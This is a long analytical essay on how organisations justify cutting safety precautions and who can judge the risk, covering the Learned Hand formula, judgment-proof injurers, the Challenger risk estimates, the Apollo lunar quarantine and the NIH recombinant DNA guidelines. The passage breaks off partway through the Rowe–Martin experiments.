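# Cutting Safety Precautions to Save Money, and Who Judges the Risk

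## How a cut in safety precautions is justified, and who can judge the risk

When a chemical company starts testing its pressure valves every two years instead of every year, and its own engineers certify that the longer interval is safe, how can anyone else tell whether they are right? A safety precaution is a measure an organisation takes to make an accident less likely or less harmful, such as a test, an inspection, a barrier, a quarantine or a promise to stop. Precautions cost money every year, while the accident they guard against may never come, so organisations review them and sometimes weaken or drop them. They usually justify the change with a new hazard assessment, a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and argue that the old precaution was stricter than the danger required. This new judgement is called a revised assessment, and whoever makes it is the assessor.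 Organisations seldom say that they are accepting more danger to save money. Revised assessments are often correct, but the assessor is frequently the party that saves the money.

### Three ways to argue for a cut

An organisation can defend a cut in safety precautions by arguing that the accident is less likely than people thought, or that it would do less harm. It can also accept the existing estimate of the danger and argue that the precaution prevents less of it than people thought, as with an inspection that almost never finds the fault it is meant to detect. It helps to keep these arguments separate, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, someone might take evidence that a chemical is less poisonous than people thought as evidence that it is less likely to leak.

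Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), once told its inspectors that relaxing a control should be exceptional. Its guidance, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (since withdrawn), gave two examples of a good reason: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than first thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. Both are arguments that an accident would do less harm, and an outsider can check them fairly easily. Arguments about an accident's likelihood are harder to check, and they cause most of the problems described below.

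It also matters whether a revised assessment rests on new evidence, such as a fresh set of tests, or on a new reading of evidence that everyone already had. Richard Feynman described a new reading in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA had begun with a rule from civil aviation that an engine could fly for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failing. Then technicians found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, which gave up the factor of two. Finally, officials proposed to stop counting these same cracks as failures and count only a completely broken blade, a definition by which no engine had ever failed. The civil aviation authority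 counted a crack as a failure.

The reasoning behind the change was that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. Feynman granted that this "may in fact be true", but objected that nobody knew it well enough to rely on it. A new interpretation can be an improvement, particularly if the people who wrote the old rule knew very little. But when the conclusion changes and the evidence doesn't, it is fair to ask why, and sometimes the reason is a change in the budget.

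### When a cut is worth making, and for whom

Courts and economists have a standard formula for weighing a precaution against the accident it prevents, which Judge Learned Hand (1947) set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. An owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of the accident multiplied by the injury *L*. The case concerned the barge *Anna C*, which broke loose from a New York pier in January 1944, drifted against a tanker whose propeller pierced her hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. The man employed to look after her had been away for twenty-one hours, and Hand ruled that her owner should have had someone aboard during the working day.

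For a cut, the probability that matters is only the part that the precaution was removing. As Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, puts it, a precaution is justified if it costs less than the reduction in expected harm that it brings about. So let *C* be the money that the cut saves, *d* the amount by which it raises the probability of an accident, and *L* the damage an accident would do. Write *p* for the probability with the precaution in place. Keeping the precaution costs everyone together *C* + *pL*: the price of the precaution plus the expected loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. Dropping it costs (*p* + *d*)*L*. Subtract one from the other, and the cut is worth making for everyone together if

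*C* > *d* × *L*.

The party that pays for the precaution does a different sum. If it would bear only a share *s* of the damage, keeping the precaution costs it *C* + *spL* and dropping it costs *s*(*p* + *d*)*L*, so the cut pays if

*C* > *s* × *d* × *L*.

When *s* is 1 the two conditions are the same. When *s* is small there is a whole range of cuts that profit the payer and cost everyone together more than they save. (Some precautions, such as evacuation plans, limit the damage and leave the probability alone. The same reasoning then applies to the probability times the rise in damage.)

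*s* can be less than 1 for ordinary reasons. A party cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the examples of someone with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, and an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. Victims may also never sue. Insurance can close the gap, but only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and sets the premium accordingly. In Shavell's model, a party with little enough to lose takes no care at all, whether it is liable for every accident it causes or only for those it causes through negligence. A party with more to lose, but still less than the damage it could do, can take too little care if it is liable for every accident, yet take proper care under a negligence rule, because proper care then frees it from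 liability.

A party that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes usually takes too little precaution. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that such a party can take more precaution than is worthwhile under certain conditions, but never when the precaution only limits the size of the harm.

Suppose a company is considering a cut in safety precautions that would save $1 million. An accident would do $5 billion of damage, but the company could lose at most $500 million, so *s* is 10%.

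| Rise in accident probability | Added expected loss, everyone | Added expected loss, payer | Net result, everyone | Net result, payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | $0.5 million | −$4 million | +$0.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 million | $0.05 million | +$0.5 million | +$0.95 million |

If the cut raises the probability of an accident by 1 in 1,000, it is a net loss for everyone together but a net gain for the company. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, it is a net gain for both. A tenfold error in this one estimate can therefore change whether the cut should happen. The cut breaks even at 1 in 5,000 for everyone together and at 1 in 500 for the company. Between those two figures, the company gains from a cut that is a net loss overall.

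The company gains from the cut in both rows, so it has no financial reason to find out which row it is in. A study that could tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 might be worth a great deal to the public but nothing to the company, which is best placed to carry it out. If someone else has to approve the cut, the company also has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

### How far estimates can be off

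Tenfold errors are common. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, he pointed out, NASA could have launched every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. For the main engines alone he collected four estimates of the chance of a failure:

| Who estimated | Chance of failure |
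|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The people with the most to gain from a reliable engine gave the lowest estimates. Four estimates are weak evidence by themselves, but their order is what one would expect from the arithmetic above.

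A clean safety record does not prove that a disaster is unlikely. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb to surgeons who report no complications: after *n* cases without a mishap, one can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 3/*n*. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 clean trials, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. Hardly any organisation has such a record for a rare disaster. Success also does not by itself make a system safer. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, looked back over thirty years of flights and calculated that the shuttle's risk had not improved appreciably during its first 25 missions, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Orr (2015) reports that this analysis put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12.

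The whole argument behind an estimate may also be mistaken. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which discusses particle colliders, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its main argument is sound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests something like a 1-in-10 or 1-in-100 chance of error for the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Suppose the assessor for the company above reports a rise of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1-in-10 chance that the reasoning is flawed and the real rise is 1 in 500. The figure to use is then about 1 in 3,400, and most of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. This is past the tipping point, so the cut is no longer worth making.

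Even numbers this rough seem worth having. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares Challenger with the risks of AI, argues that when doing nothing is itself one of the options, somebody has to choose, and imprecise, contested probabilities are all they have to go on. Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, took a different view and told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that "Statistics don't count for anything" (*The Challenger Disaster*, 1989). But refusing to write down a probability leaves it in the decision and makes it harder for anyone to object to it.

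British law deals with the problem by weighting the comparison toward safety. Since a 1949 case about a mine road, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This means *C* must be several times *d* × *L*. HSE counts harm to both workers and the public, so a small *s* does not justify a cut. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, cites multiples of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. With a multiple of ten, the $1 million cut fails the test even at 1 in 10,000. HSE says an employer may relax a control when circumstances change, as long as the remaining precautions still pass this test.

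The multiple gives only some protection against bad estimates. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. At a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year, preventing the explosion over 25 years is worth £9,283, and with a multiple of ten the company should be ready to spend about £93,000. According to the withdrawn HSE guidance, such frequencies are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. If the explosion is ten times as likely as the analyst thought, the right ceiling is about £930,000, and a company that rejected a £200,000 safeguard because of the original figure made a serious mistake even though it followed the method correctly.

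### Who can be the assessor

The organisation paying for the precautions usually knows the most about the risk, because its staff built the equipment, run it and see small failures that outsiders never hear about. But it also wants to save money, and the saving shows up before any effect on safety does. *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005) attributes organisations' drift towards danger to their measuring performance over months while being able to observe safety only indirectly, over years. People within the organisation also rarely agree about the risk. NASA's engineers and managers gave estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand, so an outsider's view of the risk depends heavily on whose estimate the organisation releases. The organisation also controls what other information outsiders see. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story about an international review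 of AI risks, mentions economic incentives that hinder transparency at AI companies.

A regulator can compare many firms and can say no, but it typically knows less about any one plant than the people who run it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) treats that ignorance as the basic weakness of regulation. Even in British nuclear safety, the operator, which pays for the precautions, writes the assessment that ONR then judges. Regulators can be ignorant of costs too, and NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* recommends that ONR learn more about the costs its decisions impose. A regulator has reason to favour caution, because it does not pay for the precaution and will take some of the blame for an accident. Pressure to keep an industry running favours leniency, though ONR's guide tells inspectors that they cannot lawfully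 weigh "keeping the lights on".

A hired auditor has technical skill and experience with other clients, but sees mostly what this client chooses to show. The auditor would also like to be hired again, and researchers have measured in experiments how this kind of dependence affects judgement.

An independent committee has no contract to lose and can recruit people who know the subject. After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission asked the National Research Council, an American scientific body, for a panel to check NASA's risk assessment. The panel worked for 14 months and reported directly to NASA's Administrator. Members of such committees want to be right in front of their peers, which is probably the best motive available. But they depend on the organisation for data, they disband once the report is done, and the organisation may be free to ignore them. A committee with standing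 and access to data provides outside review, which is a check by people who neither pay for the precaution nor answer to those who do.

The people exposed to the accident bear most of the damage and little of the cost of precautions, so they have reason to ask for more precaution than is worthwhile, just as the payer has reason to ask for less. They often know little about the machinery, sometimes because nobody has told them. Feynman wrote at the end of his appendix, quoted on the website Laboratorium (2003), that astronauts should know their risks, and that Christa McAuliffe, the schoolteacher who died on Challenger, was probably closer to knowing the true risk than NASA's management would have had the public believe. The law can give exposed people's estimates some force. *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2021) shows that when the two sides disagree about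 the probability of harm, the level of precaution depends on the injurer's estimate if the injurer is liable for every accident, and on the victim's estimate under a negligence rule.

### Why some of the cases are harmless

The seven cases below are the quarantine of Apollo crews, laboratory rules for recombinant DNA, the New Orleans floodwalls, maintenance at Alaska Airlines, an inspection at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and the safety policies of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They include cuts that did no known harm, because a collection made up only of disasters would make every cut look reckless and the warnings look clearer than they were. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* described how hindsight had made it seem that Challenger had "no chance" and that earlier shuttle missions were "sure things", when plenty could have gone wrong on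 any of them.

The absence of an accident is also poor evidence that a cut was justified. If a hundred companies each made the $1 million cut and each raised its accident probability by 1 in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of them would suffer an accident because of it. They would all look prudent, even though each had exposed other people to a risk that the savings didn't justify. A cut should therefore be judged by what the assessor knew, or could have found out, when the decision was made.

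Seven chosen cases cannot show how often cuts go wrong. That would take a count of all the cuts that organisations make, and no such count exists. The surviving records are also skewed towards failures, because investigators write thousands of pages about a cut that causes an accident, while hardly anyone records that a plant dropped an inspection and nothing happened.

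## Apollo: weakening and ending the quarantine for lunar crews, 1964–1971

The quarantine of the Apollo crews guarded against germs from the Moon, a hazard that turned out not to exist. NASA hurriedly weakened the quarantine before the first landing in July 1969, over the objections of an outside committee and with no new evidence about the Moon. It took longer over the decision to end the quarantine, which it did in April 1971, after three crews had come back healthy with rocks for biologists to test. Nobody came to harm either time.

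The worry began in 1960, when the Space Science Board, a group of scientists at the National Academy of Sciences who advised NASA, warned that life might exist elsewhere in the solar system. According to Meltzer (2011), in *When Biospheres Collide*, the board reasoned that cold, vacuum and shelter from radiation would preserve microbes very well a little way below the lunar surface. Most scientists thought the Moon was sterile, and for several years NASA did almost nothing.

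In July 1964 the board held a conference with NASA, the Army and the federal health and agriculture agencies. The participants concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon. According to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), they feared that lunar organisms might kill life on Earth directly, or thrive here and overrun it like crab grass in a lawn. They recommended isolating the astronauts for at least three weeks and examining the rocks behind biological barriers.

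### What the quarantine was and what it cost

The quarantine had to cover the whole journey from the Pacific Ocean, where the capsule would land, to Houston. The astronauts would move into a sealed travel trailer aboard the recovery ship, and the trailer would go by ship, aircraft and truck to a new building, the Lunar Receiving Laboratory. They would stay isolated until 21 days after their first contact with lunar material. Meanwhile technicians would expose plants and animals to lunar samples and watch for ill effects.

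In October 1965 NASA's engineers estimated that the laboratory would cost $9.1 million, up from an earlier estimate of $6.5 million. National Academies Press' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* attributes the increase to quarantine. But in Carter's account, the estimate rose in 1964 from just over $9 million to more than $23 million when engineers had to add biological containment, and the 1965 figure of $9.1 million left out another $7 million for equipment. The extra cost of quarantine is therefore uncertain, but it was small for NASA, which requested a budget of about $5 billion that year. Congress still cut the building's budget to $8.1 million. To stay within it, managers made the laboratory smaller, put the crew quarters in the same building as the samples and installed one vacuum system instead of two.

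George Mueller, who ran NASA's manned flight programme, told a congressional hearing in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back something deadly was one in a hundred million. At a later hearing that year he put it at one in a billion. Carter remarks that the odds had "somehow" changed by a factor of ten.

Suppose the worst case was the death of everyone then alive, about 3.6 billion people. The expected loss would be 36 lives using Mueller's first figure and about 4 using his second. In either case, a few million dollars was a reasonable price for a quarantine that worked. But these figures were not based on data, and an estimate of one in a trillion would have been equally hard to refute.

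### A committee that could object but not forbid

The Public Health Service, the federal agency responsible for keeping diseases out of the country, could legally refuse the astronauts entry. To settle who was in charge, NASA and the other agencies set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination in early 1966. ("Back contamination" meant bringing alien organisms to Earth.) Its chairman was David Sencer of the Public Health Service, who ran the national disease-control centre in Atlanta. The other members came from the Public Health Service, the departments of agriculture and the interior, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA. NASA had six of the eleven seats according to *Restricted by Whom* (Pugel, 2017), but the list of original members in *Where No Man Has Gone Before* (Compton, 1989) includes only five NASA employees.

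NASA regarded the committee as advisory. The regulatory agencies disagreed, and insisted on removing the word "advisory" from its name. After eighteen months of argument, the two sides signed an agreement in August 1967. The agencies promised to take no action that might affect the lunar programme, such as keeping the astronauts out of the country, unless every agency on the committee recommended it. NASA was on the committee, so it had a veto. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, except where the safe conduct of the mission required it. As Carter points out, NASA could have interpreted that exception to cover almost anything.

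So the committee was only partly an outside reviewer. Sencer and his colleagues from the regulatory agencies didn't pay for the mission or answer to NASA, and they could see its plans and test results. They could embarrass NASA or refuse to certify the laboratory, but they had agreed to give up the power to stop a flight on their own.

### Splashdown in 1969

The original plan was to hoist the capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the crew sealed inside. In October 1966 NASA learned that no American carrier had a deck crane rated to lift an occupied capsule in high seas, so the astronauts would have to climb out in the water. The committee accepted this at the time, reasoning that the capsule's air system would filter out microbes on the way home and that the men could wear sealed suits with respirators. But this reasoning gave too little weight to the dust that astronauts would carry into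 the capsule from the lunar surface.

Early in 1968 the committee reopened the question. The capsule had a valve that would vent cabin air as it floated, and the committee wanted a filter on the valve and an extra fan to keep the air moving. The committee also still preferred hoisting the capsule unopened. The Manned Spacecraft Center, the NASA centre in Houston that ran the flights, refused both. Its engineers said that a filter would restrict the ventilation and that swimmers would be in danger fitting one in a rough sea. They considered a system to filter the air released during descent too heavy, at 30 pounds. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, said that with a filter on the vent, carbon dioxide and heat would become intolerable within ten to twelve minutes. The centre objected to hoisting because the ship might drop the capsule. The astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned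 in an earlier programme when his capsule sank before a helicopter could lift it.

On 7 April 1969, about three months before the launch, Sencer wrote to NASA's Administrator, Thomas Paine. He complained that opening the capsule at sea made the rest of an expensive quarantine useless. Compton reports that the committee had considered recommending a delay. Instead it asked for a filter on the first mission if fitting one would not delay the launch, and on all later missions regardless. It would accept the risk on the first flight if the crew followed strict rules for keeping dust out of the capsule.

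The Center replied in May with a revised assessment. It said the astronauts would vacuum up loose dust before returning to the capsule, where higher air pressure would keep airborne dust from drifting in. During the 63-hour journey home, the canisters that absorbed carbon dioxide would also trap particles the size of bacteria. The Center concluded that the air would be clean by splashdown and that a filter on the vent would add nothing. It was arguing that the filter would prevent less harm than people had thought, and installing the filter would have delayed its own flight. The Center had some tests to support its argument. Although the committee wanted more before it would call the procedures effective, it approved the recovery plan by telephone on 19 May.

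The schedule seems to have mattered most. The launch date took priority over the committee's own request, and Carter thinks Sencer did not want to be remembered for keeping America from reaching the Moon by the end of the decade. Wolf Vishniac, the biologist who represented the National Academy of Sciences on the committee, wrote in March that Apollo's "irresistible progress" was brushing aside "inconvenient restraints". Yet a July launch left about five months before President Kennedy's deadline, the end of 1969. NASA could have delayed the launch for a filter and still met the deadline, though with less time for a second attempt if the first failed.

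Crew safety was a real concern too, and NASA's rules openly put human life ahead of quarantine. But some of the danger came from leaving the problem so late. NASA had known about the problem with the cranes since 1966, but George Low, who managed the spacecraft project, did not order a study of strengthening the capsule's lifting ring until April 1969. A stronger ring would let a ship safely raise the capsule with the crew inside. Money hardly came up in the argument. According to the New York Times report on the quarantine carried by Deccan Herald, a NASA official wrote in 1965 that the agency was morally obliged to prevent contamination even if this changed the mission's weight, cost or schedule. Four years later, however, NASA considered a 30-pound filter too heavy.

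Whether it was right to put the crew first depended on a probability that nobody could estimate to within a factor of a thousand. If hoisting had carried a 1-in-100 chance of killing all three astronauts, the expected loss would have been 0.03 lives. If Mueller's first figure was right, hoisting would have been worth that danger even if it removed only a thousandth of the risk to everyone else. If the probability was one in a trillion, the expected loss from lunar germs was less than 0.004 lives in total, and refusing to hoist was clearly correct. The danger to the crew probably received more weight than arithmetic alone would have given it, because it was familiar and the engineers could picture it.

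### Would the quarantine have worked?

At the laboratory in Houston, every section had at least one break in containment during a full rehearsal in March 1969. Sencer refused to certify the laboratory and listed 22 changes that NASA had to make. An inspector suggested testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, a disease that disables people for several days, but the Center objected and the committee also advised against it. Nobody tested containment with a live organism. Technical staff thought another rehearsal in June went as badly as the one in March, but the temporary director, a senior manager from the Center, declared it a success. Nobody from outside checked that NASA had made Sencer's changes. The laboratory's own section heads signed certificates that they were ready, the last of them less than 24 hours before splashdown.

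The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) judged the quarantine a failure. It says that any lethal microbes in the lunar material would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific and Houston. It also describes how leaving the capsule open to the ocean weakened the remaining precautions on land. Many scientists and technicians in Houston already thought the Moon was sterile, and once they knew the capsule had been open, they saw little point in following strict rules. Many breaches went unreported.

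Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, studied the archives and reached a similar conclusion. In a passage quoted in IFLScience's *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*, Degroot concludes that the most likely kinds of lunar microbe would "in all probability" have infected the astronauts, escaped into the Pacific and got out of the laboratory. He counts 24 workers exposed to lunar material in the weeks after Apollo 11 returned, whereas Carter mentions six. He finds that NASA officials knew their quarantine would probably fail against a real threat but assured the public that it would work.

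The specialists the New York Times asked about the study did not dispute this. John Rummel, a former head of planetary protection at NASA, said that "we would have been toast" if organisms able to reproduce in the ocean had been aboard. Nick Benardini, who held the post in 2023, did not defend the Apollo arrangements and said that NASA had since learned a great deal.

Even a leaky quarantine might have helped. The scientists at the 1964 conference had expected any containment to leak eventually, and hoped to slow the organisms down until somebody found a countermeasure. Three weeks of isolation might have given warning of a disease that spread between people, though it could do nothing about a microbe already growing in the sea. Christopher Kraft, who directed Apollo flights, objected to the whole idea, and in a 2001 memoir that Carter quotes he called the programme "stupid, disgusting and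 politically mandatory". Kraft turned out to be right that the Moon posed no danger, but the leaks would have mattered enormously if he had been wrong, and his being right does not excuse telling the public that a leaky quarantine was sound.

### Ending the quarantine, 1970–1971

By January 1970 two crews had walked on the Moon, and neither had fallen ill. The committee reviewed the results and recommended that NASA stop isolating crews. As Compton explains, conditions on the Moon looked hostile to life and had probably been so for billions of years. The committee still wanted the laboratory to run biological tests on the rocks and to keep the samples contained, partly because containment also kept them clean.

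The Space Science Board disagreed about the next flight. Apollo 11 and 12 had landed on the dark plains called maria, whereas Apollo 13 was going to the highlands. In February the board said that it saw no reason to drop quarantine for that mission, but that later crews could skip it unless their landing sites seemed likely to differ. Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon, and NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14, which was due to take a deep core that might differ from surface samples. That crew stayed healthy too, and on 26 April 1971 George Low signed the decision to end the quarantine.

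The decision to end the quarantine, unlike the one about splashdown, rested on new evidence. Knowledge of the Moon had been largely guesswork in 1969, but by 1971 biologists had tested samples from three places there. Money and schedule seem to have played little part. Astronauts and scientists wanted the quarantine gone, but NASA twice kept it longer than its own committee recommended. Crew safety was hardly at stake, because by then the crews were going through the quarantine without harm.

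Clean samples from so few sites proved very little about the rest of the Moon. If each landing site is treated as a random draw from the whole Moon, three clean sites show with 95% confidence only that no more than about 63% of sites contain organisms. When the committee made its recommendation, it had only two sites, for which the figure is 78%. The tests were also narrow, because in 1967 Vishniac had persuaded the committee to look only for infectious organisms in order to use up less of the rock. Such tests could miss organisms that were harmless to the laboratory species.

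The case for ending quarantine therefore depended on the Moon being much the same everywhere. There was good reason to think so, since the whole surface is airless and exposed to radiation. The case was weaker for the subsurface, where the Space Science Board had said in 1960 that microbes might survive. That possibility made both the board's caution about new terrain and NASA's caution about the deep core reasonable. The case became more complicated when scientists found living bacteria from Earth in a camera that Apollo 12 had brought back from an old robotic lander. They concluded at the time that the bacteria had survived on the Moon for almost three years, but later researchers suspected that the camera had picked them up after its return.

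By 1971 the quarantine also provided less protection than its designers had intended. Three capsules had opened in the Pacific, so any organism common on the Moon had already had a chance to escape. Isolating later crews could help only against something the first three crews had not encountered. That benefit was small, partly because containment had been weak in 1969, and the evidence was probably good enough to justify giving it up. The last three missions brought back about three quarters of all the lunar material that Apollo collected, by Pugel's count, and it contained no life either, though nobody could have known that when Low signed the decision to end the quarantine.

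## Recombinant DNA: relaxing laboratory containment, 1976–1982

Recombinant DNA work, which joins genes from different species, alarmed its inventors although it had not hurt anyone. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for much of America's medical research, issued strict safety rules for it. NIH relaxed them substantially in December 1978 and kept relaxing them until 1982. As with the Apollo missions, the feared hazard never appeared. The safety record is now far longer than the one from three Apollo crews, but much of it accumulated after NIH had decided to relax the rules.

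The technique uses plasmids, small loops of DNA that many bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, inserts a piece of DNA from a fly, a frog or a person, and puts the loop back into a bacterium. When the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign piece along with its own genes. Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own, so the result is not a hybrid of the two species. The method gives scientists large amounts of a single gene to study and can make bacteria produce scarce proteins such as insulin.

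Most of the work used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object to putting the virus's genes anywhere near a gut bacterium. Other scientists worried about bacteria that would make a toxin or a hormone inside their host. An escaped organism could keep multiplying after the experiment ended, and if it caused cancer, years might pass before anybody noticed.

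In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee turned that agreement into detailed guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director, who later wrote the history above, released them in June 1976.

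### What the 1976 guidelines required

The guidelines set out four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft statement of the guidelines' environmental effects, estimated what each level would cost.

| Level | Laboratory | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary microbiology laboratory with open benches | Not significant |
| P2 | The same, with limited access and a safety cabinet for work that produces a lot of airborne droplets | Not significant |
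| P3 | Separate from public areas, with air flowing inwards and all open vessels inside cabinets | $5,000 per cabinet, one for every three workers; $200 per square foot for ventilation |
| P4 | Sealed zone with airtight glove cabinets, showers, and sterilisation of all waste | About $750,000 for two rooms of 10 by 20 feet |

Researchers also had to use bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The basic choice was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had been grown in laboratories ever since. For riskier experiments, they had to use versions that were even less likely to survive, such as ones that needed nutrients scarce in nature or were sensitive to sunlight and bile.

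Each type of experiment needed a particular combination of laboratory and bacterium. DNA from monkeys needed stricter containment than DNA from simpler organisms, because it was more likely to carry something that could harm people. NIH banned some experiments, including any that used DNA from the more dangerous germs. Its rules were also stricter than the proposals scientists had made at Asilomar, which would have required only minimal containment for some work with a harmless segment of SV40. NIH required P3 or P4 for that work. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH money, but the rules did not bind private companies.

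### Money, delay and the pressure to relax

For most universities, the expense began at P3. Harvard's P3 laboratory cost about $600,000, according to Curtis's *Work on P-3 Labs Almost Completed*, even after the university reduced its size to save money. That figure overstates the cost of the guidelines, since the laboratory was also meant for work on tumour viruses and included features that NIH did not require. In November 1977, the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Lab Completion Postponed* reported that builders would probably finish the laboratory by January, but that renovations elsewhere in the building would keep scientists out for several more months.

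NIH thought that fewer than 30 sites in the country could qualify for P4 work. It acknowledged that many permitted experiments would have to wait for a suitable laboratory or an approved strain of weakened bacteria. Some experiments never took place. Janet Mertz, a student of Berg's, made a recombinant molecule in 1972 but never copied it in bacteria because, according to The Scientist, the bar on copying viral cancer genes lasted until 1979.

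At a meeting about tumour viruses in January 1973, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, said that the National Cancer Institute, a part of NIH, would have to pay for safety or else declare all the viruses not dangerous. The remark concerned a different set of precautions, but it describes the temptation to avoid paying for safety by declaring that there is no danger.

By 1977, however, many of the complaints were not about money. Yanofsky, a leading Stanford biologist, wrote to Fredrickson objecting to any restrictions on most P1 and P2 work, which NIH thought would cost almost nothing extra (Yanofsky 1977). He argued that this work hardly differed from thirty years of earlier genetics, which had produced no new disease as far as he knew, and that it was unrealistic to ask scientists to follow procedures they believed were pointless. Scientists also feared that Congress would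 regulate them. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and a finding of low risk was the best argument against them. Construction costs were a motive for relaxing P3 and P4, but scientists' impatience and their wish to govern themselves were probably at least as important.

### The revised assessment

In 1976 NIH tried to estimate the danger of a hypothetical low-risk experiment. It put the chance that an organism would escape at 1 in 100, the chance that it would survive at 1 in 10,000, and the chance that it would settle somewhere it could multiply at 1 in a million. Nobody could estimate the later steps, such as making enough of a harmful protein to hurt someone, so NIH treated them as certain. The combined chance of harm was therefore one in a trillion.

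NIH warned that this figure had to be compared with the number of organisms in the experiment. A millilitre of culture can hold about a billion bacteria, so a litre can hold about a trillion. If the estimate applies to each bacterium, a litre would cause one harmful escape on average. Clearly, either the later steps were far from certain or the earlier estimates were too high, but in 1976 nobody could say by how much.

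Experience with ordinary germs was more reassuring. NIH cited a review of 36 laboratory outbreaks between 1925 and 1975, which caused more than 1,000 infections. Everyone infected had some connection to the laboratory, even though almost all the outbreaks came from places that had made no serious effort to control their air and waste. This is fairly good evidence that the public was safe, but much less reassuring for the people who worked in the laboratories.

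In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. After half a century in laboratories, K-12 was bad at living in the human gut, and a stray piece of DNA was very unlikely to supply the combination of abilities a bacterium needs to cause an epidemic. The British scientists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 seldom passed its plasmids to other gut bacteria.

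Scientists at Falmouth therefore largely reinterpreted old evidence, but they had a respectable reason to do so. Few of the molecular biologists at Asilomar knew much about infectious disease. When Anderson asked one panel how many of its members had handled germs that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Fredrickson adds that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the calculations about K-12. Specialists in infection had much more influence at Falmouth. Having better-qualified people re-examine the evidence is a sounder way to revise an assessment than redefining an engine failure, as NASA proposed.

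There was also new evidence, but it was mixed. Biologists discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that interrupt the instructions for making a protein. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to make anything harmful in them. But researchers were also learning how to make bacteria produce human proteins deliberately, which showed that this barrier did not protect against a carefully designed gene.

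Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on NIH's committee, was perhaps the most persuasive convert. In August 1974 he answered Berg's appeal with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions in some respects, and he promised to stop some of his own experiments. By June 1977 he regarded experiments in E. coli K-12 as harmless and wanted NIH to ease containment for them (Curtiss 1977). As a researcher he stood to benefit from looser rules, but he had been willing to give up work when he thought the danger was real.

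### The Rowe–Martin experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, led a direct test of whether bacteria carrying a virus's genes could infect an animal. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Their team put polyoma's DNA into weakened K-12, then gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or injection. None of the mice became infected.

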